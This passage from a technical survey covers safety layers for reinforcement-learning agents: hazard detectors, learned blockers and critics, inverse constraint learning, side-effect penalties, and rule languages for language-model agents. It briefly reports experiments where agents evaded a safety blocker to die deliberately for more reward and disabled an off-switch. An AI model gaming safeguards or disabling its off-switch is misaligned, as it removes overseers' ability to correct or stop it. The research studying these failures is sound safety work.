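A perfect layer would score 0 percent in the third column and 100 percent in the last. With new objects in the grabbing task, the difference between these two columns shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, so the layer barely distinguished forbidden objects from allowed ones. In the wiping task, the difference fell only from 18 to 14 points, but collisions with the forbidden object rose.

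Better recognition alone would not make this layer safe. In the main tests with familiar objects, the researchers gave one version of the layer the objects' exact positions. The arm still hit a forbidden object in 46 percent of grabbing episodes, the same as with camera images. In the wiping task, exact positions reduced the figure from 72 to 48 percent. The layer had learned from experience to estimate which movements were safe, and those estimates could be wrong even with exact positions.

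A rule may also name something that isn't there. In a stacking task, Tabbara and colleagues told the arm to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the only objects of that colour were cylinders. In 64 percent of episodes, it grasped only those cylinders. That may be what the user wanted, but a user who needed a cube would prefer the arm to stop.

The researchers also tested whether eleven vision-language models could replace the simulator's own test for violations. They used 250 images with a violation and 250 without. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, 75.8 percent, but recognised only 56.4 percent of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6 percent but also raised false alarms on 64.4 percent of the safe images. Five models recognised less than 10 percent of the violations. If such a model supplied the labels for training a safety layer, the layer would learn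 the model's mistakes as part of the rule.

A detector can even appear to work for the wrong reason. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined a safety score based on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. The score compares each frame of a simulated car race with captions about safe and dangerous driving. In 130 collisions, the score began to fall about 20 steps before contact, as a useful warning signal should.

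But the fall in similarity was clear when hazards were far away and uncertain when they were near. Before a collision, the images' similarity to negated captions for safe driving fell almost as much as their similarity to the originals. Captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how much the image looked like a racing car on a track. A car drifting off course looks less like that scene and is also more likely to crash.

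This kind of signal depends on the camera view. In the racing environment, the score fell reliably before collisions only in the driver's view. In a robot navigation task, it did so only in views from above. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the standard view from above gave no warning.

Counting crashes would not have revealed the problem. In a harder MetaDrive task, agents trained with the score had fewer catastrophes than agents trained without it, but replacing the score with a constant worked about as well. An engineer therefore has to test the detector directly, on labelled images from the new environment. If it recognises all of 299 randomly chosen hazards, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent. Keeping the chance of any miss in 100 independent encounters to 5 percent requires a miss rate of no more than about one in 1,950. To show that with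 the same confidence, the detector would have to recognise about 5,800 randomly chosen hazards without an error.

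## Constraints learned from data instead of written by hand

A detector can look only for hazards that somebody thought to name. Giacobbe and colleagues needed 43 properties for about 30 simple video games, and there are many more ways to cause harm in a kitchen or on a street. Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-coding "does not scale up to complex domains in which accidents are diverse". Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to be Safe* that manually engineered methods do not generalise to new environments or robots. Learning has replaced such methods elsewhere in AI, and they see no reason to treat safety differently. If they are right, learned constraints should carry over better than hand-written ones.

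### A blocker trained on human interventions

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested a way to learn from human interventions in three Atari games. In Pong, the paddle had to stay out of the zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent was not to shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was not to lose a life on the first level, which happens mainly when the Coyote catches it. Nobody wrote a detector or an action rule for these outcomes. The procedure had three stages:

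1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed an action that would cause the forbidden outcome, the person blocked it, and the agent received a penalty.
2. A program used the recorded screen images and proposed actions to train a neural network, the "blocker", to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

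Unprotected agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Protected agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. At the lower rate, 10 million frames of training would still include about 1,000 deaths.

With an earlier blocker for Road Runner, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to that of an unprotected agent. Dying at the right moment made the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker missed the danger because this position looked different from those in its training data. They spent 20 minutes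 correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The researchers also tested agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them. These agents never completely stopped causing them. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a protected Pong agent proposed a forbidden move. While the agent was still learning, it did so in about one episode in 80. When they switched off both learning and random choice, it never did. They attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids the zone gets no more examples of what happens there, so its estimate of the danger drifts. A blocker therefore has to stay in place after the agent has learned the game.

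### New agents and new dynamics

Saunders and colleagues reused the Pong blocker, without retraining it, on agents with other network designs or another learning algorithm. They also tried it on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agents could still master the game. A person therefore doesn't have to repeat the supervision for each new agent.

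However, all these agents played the same version of Pong, so the correct label for each combination of state and action stayed the same even when a new agent visited different states. If the dynamics change, the correct label can change too. Suppose the paddle moves 4 pixels per step, and a person blocks "down" only when the paddle is less than 4 pixels above the zone. The blocker learns that "down" is safe from 6 pixels above. In a new version where the paddle moves 8 pixels per step, the same action from the same position takes the paddle into the zone.

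More varied training images from the original game would not prevent the error in the faster Pong, because the images are already familiar and only the right answer has changed. A program that recognises unusual images might have detected the problem in Road Runner, where the blocker failed on an unfamiliar screen, but the faster Pong has no unusual images to detect. The blocker has the same weakness as a hand-written action rule, since the paddle's old speed is built into its decisions.

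An engineer could supervise the agent again in the faster game. The time this takes is

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In the Pong experiment, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

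The figure for ρ was low because an untrained agent often tries to enter the zone. Once the agent had learned to stay away, ρ rose to about 100,000. With an agent this cautious from the start, collecting 120 examples would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. An engineer who moves a well-trained agent to slightly different dynamics may face this problem, because the agent rarely makes the mistakes the blocker needs to learn from.

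Human supervision also takes longer when some situations are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising it would take at least a year. They suggest calling in the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar states, or using agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes to collect examples faster. The first method would have to recognise every new danger and detect changes in dynamics, which may not be visible on the screen.

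### Critics that estimate the risk of failure

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes a given action. It learns from the agent's own failures instead of from a person's interventions. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. They then use it to filter the agent's actions while the agent learns a harder task.

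People still provide the outcome rule and its detector. The detector I(s) is 1 if, for example, the robot has fallen over or dropped an object, and 0 otherwise. The critic learns which actions lead to such states, so it replaces the knowledge of the dynamics. Its estimate satisfies

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ makes a failure count for less the further away it is. The agent samples several actions, discards those with a Q above a threshold and chooses among the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest Q.

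The discount factor γ limits the critic's horizon. If failure is certain in k steps, Q is γᵏ. With the paper's default settings, γ is 0.7 and the filter rejects actions with a Q above 0.1. It therefore rejects an action that leads to certain failure in six steps (Q ≈ 0.118) but allows one that leads to certain failure in seven (Q ≈ 0.082). If the robot needs seven steps to recover its balance under new dynamics, the filter can react too late even if the critic's estimates are exact.

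Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three problems:

- In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round. It fell in about 1 percent of the time while learning the new task.
- A four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5 percent of the time during the second stage. Without it, the robot fell about three times as often.
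- A robotic hand had to turn a cube further than it had during pre-training. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method in the comparison, but an agent without a critic performed the task better. The researchers say that the critic could be too cautious here.

The threshold affected how much risk the agent accepted. In the navigation task, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 walked round the lava, and one with a threshold of 0.2 took the bridge.

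The new speed and the larger rotation change the task but not the physics. In two further tests after pre-training, the researchers increased the friction of the walking robot's feet by 25 percent, and randomised the friction and the masses of its body and legs. They report that the agent could still learn safely, which is direct evidence that a critic can still work after some change in dynamics. But the 25 percent increase was modest and gave the robot more grip, so a slippery floor would probably have been a harder test.

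The safety theorem in the paper assumes that the critic is exact, that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets later, and that a safe action always exists. The critic is defined using the transition function of the pre-training task, so it can be exact for the old dynamics and wrong for the new ones. The proof still applies the critic's estimates to the new task, which is valid only if the two tasks carry the same risks of failure. Covering more states doesn't remove this condition, just as more images would not have helped the Pong blocker.

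### Constraints inferred from an expert's behaviour

Both methods above require someone to recognise a failure or dangerous action when it occurs. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the forbidden states and actions from demonstrations by an expert who avoids them.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the upper one, although this earns less reward. From this choice, a program can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, even without any information about lions.

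The method assumes that an expert usually chooses behaviour with a high reward. The probability of a sequence of states and actions τ is proportional to exp(β · r(τ)) if τ obeys the constraints, and zero otherwise, where r(τ) is the total reward and β describes how consistently the expert maximizes it. Suppose the lower bridge earns 10 points, the upper one earns 6, and β is 1. Without a constraint, the expert would take the upper bridge with a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹⁰), or about 1.8 percent. If the expert takes the upper bridge in all 20 demonstrations, a ban on the lower bridge explains this far better than chance.

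For larger problems, Anwar and colleagues use a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The program first trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraints. It then compares this agent with the expert, raising the network's values for what the expert does and lowering them for what the agent does. It repeats these steps until the two behave alike. An extra term in the calculation favours constraints that forbid as little as possible.

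One test used a grid world similar to the "boat race", in which an agent can collect reward by moving back and forth over one tile. The program learned from an expert that sailed round the track, and the constraints it learned prevented this trick. In two other tests, simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant could move backwards more easily than forwards, but a constraint forbade positions with x below −3. Agents trained with the learned constraints performed as well as the experts.

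The researchers then transferred the constraint learned on Ant to two other robots. Ant-Broken is the same robot with two of its legs disabled, and Point is a much simpler robot whose task is to move in a circle. Both reached expert-level performance with the constraint. With constraints from two rival methods, they broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the rules and had their episodes cut short as a result. Those constraints were too restrictive, though one of the rival methods had worked as well as this one on the original robots. Good results in the environment where a constraint was learned are therefore weak evidence that it will carry over to others.

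Disabling two legs changes the dynamics considerably, so this is a real success. But the constraint concerns a place, and "x must not be below −3" means the same for any robot. Transfer to Point also required retraining the constraint network on only Ant's x and y coordinates, because Point has no leg joints. The outcome rule carried over, but each new robot still had to learn which movements to avoid, and it could break the rule during that training.

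### Several constraints that fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations often don't show which constraint the expert is obeying. In the earlier corridor, with ice in cells 3 and 4 and lava in cell 5, suppose that a coin in cell 5 gives an agent that ignores the rule a reason to enter the lava. The expert never enters cell 3, because it would slide into the lava. A ban on cell 3, 4 or 5 alone would explain this behaviour about equally well.

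The choice matters when the dynamics change. If ordinary floor replaces the ice, a ban on cell 5 keeps the agent out of only the lava, while a ban on cell 3 also keeps it out of two safe cells. If a new agent can also jump over a cell, the ban on cell 3 no longer protects it, because it can jump from cell 2 to cell 4 and walk into the lava. Demonstrations from a second corridor, in which the expert walks through cells 3 and 4 on ordinary floor, would rule out two of the three explanations. Demonstrations under varied dynamics can help a program distinguish a forbidden outcome from the precautions that prevent it.

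Randomness makes this separation harder. The probability model that Anwar and colleagues use is valid only for deterministic dynamics. Applying it to a game with chance amounts to assuming that the expert can choose the random events as well as its own actions. Suppose an expert on a slippery floor stays two cells away from lava. A method that accounts for slipping can infer a ban on the lava alone. A method that ignores slipping may also ban the neighbouring cells, and the agent would then avoid those cells even on a dry floor.

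*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) changes the probability model to allow for chance. The researchers tested the new method in a grid world where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its chosen action. As this happened more often, the older methods did worse, while the new one lost only a little reward and committed slightly more violations. The researchers also repeated the transfer from Ant to the broken ant and Point, and got slightly better results than Anwar and colleagues' method. They caution that the benchmarks mostly use simple constraints on location, and call for harder ones, such as constraints involving several objects.

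A constraint can also absorb parts of the expert's task. Suppose every demonstration shows a robot carrying a tray to the right. A program might conclude that moving left is forbidden, which would make the constraint useless for a goal on the left. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, address this problem by splitting the expert's apparent reward into two parts:

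r = r_task + r_constraint.

The program attributes as much of the behaviour as it can to the task and treats only the remainder as the constraint. It doesn't need an exact task reward, but a person has to list the quantities the task may depend on, such as the distance to the goal. For a new task, an engineer replaces the task part and keeps the constraint.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations for each. The first task was to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The second was to keep a set distance from a curved wall, and the third was to press firmly enough on a curved surface. They tested the constraints learned from the demonstrations on new walls, surfaces and objects. In 6,000 tray-carrying tests with three types of object, the method succeeded in up to 89.1 percent of cases. The older inverse method succeeded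 far less often with the two new objects, and the gap between the two methods' success rates reached 72 percent.

The new objects balance differently, so this test changes the dynamics as well as the appearance. The 15-degree limit is still correct, but the robot needs different movements to stay within it. As with the ants, the agent had to learn these movements by training with the new object. The researchers also used a real robot arm, which learned the constraint with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one. During learning, a motor with wires put the object back on the tray after each failure. This method suits plastic shapes, but it would not work for hot soup, which can't be put back once it spills.

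The tests by Baert and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues used demonstrations from programs trained with hand-written constraints. This lets researchers compare the learned constraint with the true one, but it limits the experiments to rules that somebody could write, while the main argument for learning constraints concerns accidents too varied to list.

### Symbolic rules collected from accidents

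Another way to learn a constraint is to keep a list of mistakes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a shield that starts with no such list, stores each combination of state and action that turns out to be catastrophic, and blocks that action in that state from then on. The approach assumes discrete states, a list of common mistakes short enough to keep in memory, and an agent that can recognise a catastrophic mistake as it happens. The last assumption avoids the hard problem of working out which action was the mistake. The decision that caused a car crash, for example, may have come long before the impact.

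A list of exact state-action combinations helps little in a new level. If the agent went right from one cell and landed in lava, the entry does not help it in any other cell. *A Rule-Based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses accidents to derive rules that also block other mistakes leading to the same catastrophic outcome. In a grid world, such a rule might be "do not go right when lava is directly to the right". People wrote the same kind of action rule for Freeway, but here a program writes it after an accident.

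The argument for reuse is that an action's danger often doesn't depend on the task, even though the best action does. Driving into a wall is harmful whether the car is delivering a parcel or collecting a passenger. The shield keeps its rules when the task changes, and several agents can share them. If ten cars each had to learn the same 30 dangers from one accident per danger, they would have 300 accidents in total. If they shared what they learned, they would have only 30, provided the rules fully covered each danger.

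Shperberg and colleagues tested the shield on several autonomous driving tasks. They report that it led to significantly fewer unsafe outcomes than PPO alone and also increased the reward. The agents still have to experience each kind of accident at least once.

Sharing rules also requires that the same action have similar effects for each agent. Suppose a car learns from accidents to start braking 25 metres before an obstacle. A loaded van that needs 40 metres to stop would follow the shared rule and crash. The van could then add its own rule, but the shared list would need a condition for the type of vehicle, or the car would also have to start braking at 40 metres.

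Nikonova, Xue and Renz, who wrote rules by hand for Freeway and Crossroad, have also moved towards learned rules. *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* proposes an agent that infers rules from the spatial relations it has observed. The rules are meant to help it avoid danger in states it has not seen and adapt faster when the environment changes.

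### Hand-written safeguards that shape later learning

In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024), people write the safety rules, but the agent is meant to learn caution that persists when it moves on to other tasks. The approach is inspired by how a parent exposes a child to risk in stages.

Each rule is a "safeguard", an automaton like those used to compute shields. In one example, a grid world based on the game Minecraft, the basic safeguards forbid lava and a hostile creature called a creeper. A later safeguard lets the agent enter lava once it has collected wood and visited a workbench, since it can then build a bridge. Another lets it deal with the creeper once it has collected wood and iron and visited a smith's table, where it can make a sword.

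If the agent breaks the rule, it receives a penalty instead of the normal reward. The agent trains on a series of tasks with different safeguards so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Omi and colleagues report that this approach came close to the minimum number of violations in the grid world, the video game environment VizDoom and the fine-tuning of a language model. The methods they compared it with did worse.

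The automaton specifies the order of events, such as "workbench before lava", and contains no model of the dynamics. An engineer can therefore reuse it in a world where the agent moves faster, provided that the labels are still correct. The learned caution depends more on the environment where the agent was trained. An agent that has learned to walk one cell away from still lava may be too close if the lava starts to flow.

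The safeguard also penalises a violation instead of blocking it, so the agent's first steps in a new task depend on what it has learned before. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, agents gradually forgot a danger despite a large penalty, so a penalty alone may not be enough. An engineer could use the safeguards to train the agent and a separate safety layer to block any violations it still attempts.

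### What people still have to supply

None of these methods works without human input, and most of the experiments changed only part of the environment.

| Method | What the program learns | What people supply | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker | Which actions to block | Hours of supervision | Other agents in the same game |
| Safety critic | The risk of each action | A detector for failures and a place to fail safely | Harder tasks, higher friction, varied masses |
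| Inverse constrained learning | Forbidden states and actions | Demonstrations and a task reward | Disabled legs, a different robot and task |
| Reward decomposition | A task reward and a constraint | Demonstrations and a list of task features | New objects, walls and surfaces |
| Accumulated rules | Forbidden actions in described situations | A way to recognise catastrophes | Several driving tasks |
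| Progressive safeguards | General caution | Automata and labels | New safety rules |

Inverse methods had the clearest successes under new dynamics. Their constraints described an outcome, such as a forbidden area or a maximum tilt, and the agents learned how to comply. A hand-written rule about the same outcome would have carried over too. On the broken ant, the learned constraint at best matched the rule that the expert had obeyed. Learning a constraint has more to offer when nobody can write the rule. Road Runner, which had the most varied catastrophes of the three games, came closest to such a case, but the blocker still failed to prevent some deaths.

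Learned constraints are also harder to correct. In the Pong example with the faster paddle, an engineer can fix the written rule by replacing 4 pixels with 8. A trained blocker has no such number to change, so the engineer has to train it on new examples from the faster game.

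## Side-effect penalties as a rule for every environment

A learned constraint covers only the kinds of harm that appear in its training data. Some researchers have tried to do without lists and examples of harm by penalising the agent for side effects, which are changes to the environment that its task does not require. They look for one formula that can measure such changes in any environment.

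### The argument from brittleness

Leike and colleagues argue for a general approach with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who set a task also want things they don't mention. The robot should not break a vase on its way, scratch the furniture or bump into anyone.
2. A reward for moving the box leaves the agent indifferent to everything else, so it will break the vase if that saves time.
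3. Writing down every unstated constraint takes a lot of work, and the resulting list is brittle and unlikely to generalise well.
4. The agent therefore needs a general heuristic against side effects, which would also protect things that nobody listed.

Their example of the approach criticised in step 3 is *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), in which people give a planning program two kinds of constraint. "Dont-disturb" constraints override the program's goals, while "restore" constraints, which cover conditions to put back afterwards, do not. The program protects only the conditions that someone has written down.

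The first two steps are hard to dispute. Leike and colleagues assert the third without testing it, though the properties that Giacobbe and colleagues wrote by hand for Atari games give some idea of the work involved. The fourth step follows only if a general heuristic needs less adjustment for each environment than a list does.

### When a short list may be enough

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues propose a general penalty but concede that explicit penalties can be sufficient in a narrow set of environments. For example, a warehouse robot could damage thousands of things, but its operator might accept scuffed paint and forbid only hitting a person, toppling a shelf and blocking a fire exit. The list has to include the severe outcomes but can leave out other unwanted ones.

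A ban also holds however much reward the agent could gain by breaking it, whereas an agent weighs a penalty against its reward. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the penalty because it is more flexible. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, since that requires breaking eggs. But a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for causing an injury.

A short list of side effects to avoid is less convincing when the robot moves to a hospital, because someone then has to realize that pulling out an oxygen line belongs on the list.

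### A box in a corner

Leike and colleagues turned the problem into a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent gets the usual 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. On the shortest path, it pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out, because it can push but not pull. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can later move it back.

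The hidden performance function deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one beside a continuous wall, but the visible reward does not depend on where the box is. If the short path takes 5 steps and the long one 7, the short path earns a visible reward of 45 and a performance score of 35, while the long path earns 43 on both. A2C and Rainbow both learned to earn high reward without regard to whether they could move the box back.

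In a box-pushing game, an engineer could add the rule "never push a box into a corner". In a version where the agent can also pull boxes, this rule would forbid a harmless move, since the agent could pull the box back out. A penalty for moves the agent can't undo would shrink automatically once the agent had learned to pull.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's current state s with a baseline state b, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty is the average loss of access to all the states in the environment:

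d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. In a deterministic environment, reach(s, x) is γᴺ, where N is the fewest steps the agent needs to get from s to x. If the agent can't reach x, reach(s, x) is 0. With γ = 1, reach(s, x) is 1 whenever the agent can reach x, however many steps it takes. The agent maximizes its task reward minus β · d, where β is the penalty's weight.

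Suppose the box task has 100 states and an agent that waits can reach 80 of them. After pushing the box right, it can reach 60 of those 80, and after pushing it into the corner, only 10. With γ = 1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.7. If the agent incurs each penalty once, its total reward is 43 − 0.2β on the long path and 45 − 0.7β on the short one, so it takes the long path only if β is above 4. If the short path saved 10 steps instead of 2, β would have to be above 20.

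A simpler penalty, based on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, fails on the box task. If the agent pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore the exact starting state whichever way it first pushes. Both paths therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability led to nearly optimal performance on this task.

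### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could earn under Rᵢ if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares a with a "no-op" action ∅, in which the agent does nothing:

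penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent maximizes R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)/scale(s), where λ is the penalty's weight and scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

In the box task, one auxiliary goal might give 1 point for every step the box spends in its original place. With a discount factor of 0.996, this goal is worth 250 points if the agent leaves the box alone. It is still worth about 245 if the agent pushes the box right and needs five steps to put it back, but it is worth nothing if the agent pushes the box into the corner. If this is the only auxiliary goal and λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.01 points for the push to the right and 0.67 for the push into the corner. In Turner and colleagues' version of the task, reaching the main goal earned 1 point.

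They generated each auxiliary reward function by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1, rather than choosing such a convenient goal. Five of these functions were enough to protect the box. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. A box stuck in a corner puts many states out of reach, and some of those states have value under most random goals.

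Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues included increases because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps options it would otherwise lose. In their test, agents penalised only for decreases disabled the switch, while an agent that was also penalised for increases and used a model to plan ahead did not.

### The baseline for measuring change

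Both penalties depend on what counts as no change. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines.

The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the starting state, so the agent is penalized if that state becomes unreachable. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the starting state becomes unreachable once the person eats it. The agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent this, although it could have reached its goal just as quickly without interfering.

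A second baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. In a test of this baseline, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. With several versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the penalty treated the intact vase as a continuing side effect.

The third, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. It avoided both problems, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. The penalty therefore has to compare simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, which requires a model of the environment's dynamics. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model.

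Nothing in the box task moves unless the agent moves it, so the first two baselines are identical there. A penalty that works in that task can still fail in a room with a conveyor belt.

### Tests in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent earns points for creating living cells in marked places or removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on green patterns, which are often so fragile that disturbing one cell can destroy the whole pattern.

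The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent's run with those that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley say researchers should use this score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

The first penalty tested was a simple one for every cell that differed from its starting state. In static levels where the agent had to create patterns, a weight of 1 reduced side effects on green cells from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 48 to 42 percent. Other levels contained "spawners", which create yellow cells at random. When the agent had to remove patterns there, a weight of 0.5 increased the disturbance of yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. In a navigation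 task, a weight of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64 to 6.7 percent without reducing side effects.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of states, so learning to pursue a goal with a separate random value for each state would take far too much data. They used a different kind of auxiliary reward and trained in three stages:

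1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a program trained an encoder to compress the observed images into a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward.
2. Over the next million steps, a network learned the Q-values for this reward.
3. The agent learned the task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the results with those of PPO trained without a penalty.

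| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower than PPO | 63% of PPO's |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns | Similar to PPO | About 75% of PPO's |

A penalty for every changed cell, similar to the one Wainwright and Eckersley tried, reduced side effects in two of the static tasks but also the agent's reward. In environments with spawners, the agent usually earned no reward under this penalty.

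The researchers trained and tested these agents on the same sets of eight levels. In a further experiment on the first task, some agents met a new level in every episode. With a larger encoder, the penalty could still reduce side effects significantly without lowering the reward, although side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The default settings gave just over half of PPO's side effects in this experiment, compared with the earlier 28 percent, so the benefit may vary considerably with the levels used.

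### What has to be fitted again

Comparing attainable goals worked in both the box task and SafeLife, but the details changed. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals instead of by scale(s). Learning the auxiliary goal took 1.1 million of the 5 million training steps, and they repeated it for each set of levels. If the dynamics change afterwards, the old Q-values may be wrong, as with a safety critic. The penalty also doesn't block any actions, so the agent can still cause damage while it learns.

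The number of auxiliary goals that works well can also differ between environments. The penalty needed about five in the box task, but in SafeLife it worked well with one and poorly with four or eight. Turner and colleagues could not explain this.

There is better evidence for reusing the penalty's weight, λ. "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" tuned its settings on one SafeLife task and kept them for the other three, apart from changes to the training schedule. But the agent was more cautious with a final λ of 0.5 than with 0.1, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

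For each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance function. An engineer in a new environment has no such function, and anyone who could write one would need a general penalty much less.

The designer also has to define "doing nothing". The original box task offers only left, right, up and down, so Turner and colleagues added a no-op action to their version. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the method for supervising AI systems, and the designer still has to supply the auxiliary goals and a baseline action.

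### When doing nothing is harmful

Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm "through inaction". A penalty that treats inaction as neutral omits the second half of this law. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a self-driving car with such a penalty might stop steering because it calculates that this is the least disruptive action.

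Attainable utility preservation could penalize an agent for preventing a crash. Suppose a car in a bend will crash unless it steers now. An auxiliary goal is worth 250 points if the car stays on the road and 10 if it crashes. The penalty for steering is then (250 − 10)/10 = 24, which, with λ = 0.67, reduces the agent's reward by about 16 points. Counting only decreases in the auxiliary goal's value would remove this penalty, but also the protection for the off-switch.

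Krakovna and colleagues describe another problem, using the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. Doing nothing always leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. They suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline than doing nothing, but note that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task. An engineer would have to write a different one for a robot in a kitchen.

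The penalties can also discourage harmless or useful changes. An agent that clears a blocked corridor can then reach more places, and attainable utility preservation penalises that increase. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising both increases and decreases can hinder desirable changes more than penalising only decreases does.

Conversely, an action can harm people without reducing the agent's own options. An agent that locks a door and keeps the key can still go everywhere, but it may have trapped somebody inside. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda for groups of AI agents, proposes preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene, rather than a single agent's options. Designers would then have to specify which interventions matter.

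A penalty for lost options would be small when harm is reversible, even in Freeway, where the chicken can climb up again after a collision. An engineer who wants to prevent collisions there still needs the rule about cars.

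## Rule layers for agents built on language models

A language model can also act as an agent. It reads the task and the results so far, and chooses the next action, which may be a payment, a piece of code or a robot's movement. Unlike the agents in Freeway, it doesn't need separate training for each environment, and it has already learned from text that water damages laptops. Engineers also restrict these agents with rules, because a model that usually acts sensibly can still send money to the wrong person.

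### A rule language for actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (an event, such as a proposed action), a check (the conditions under which the rule applies) and a response. One of their rules for a household robot reads:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

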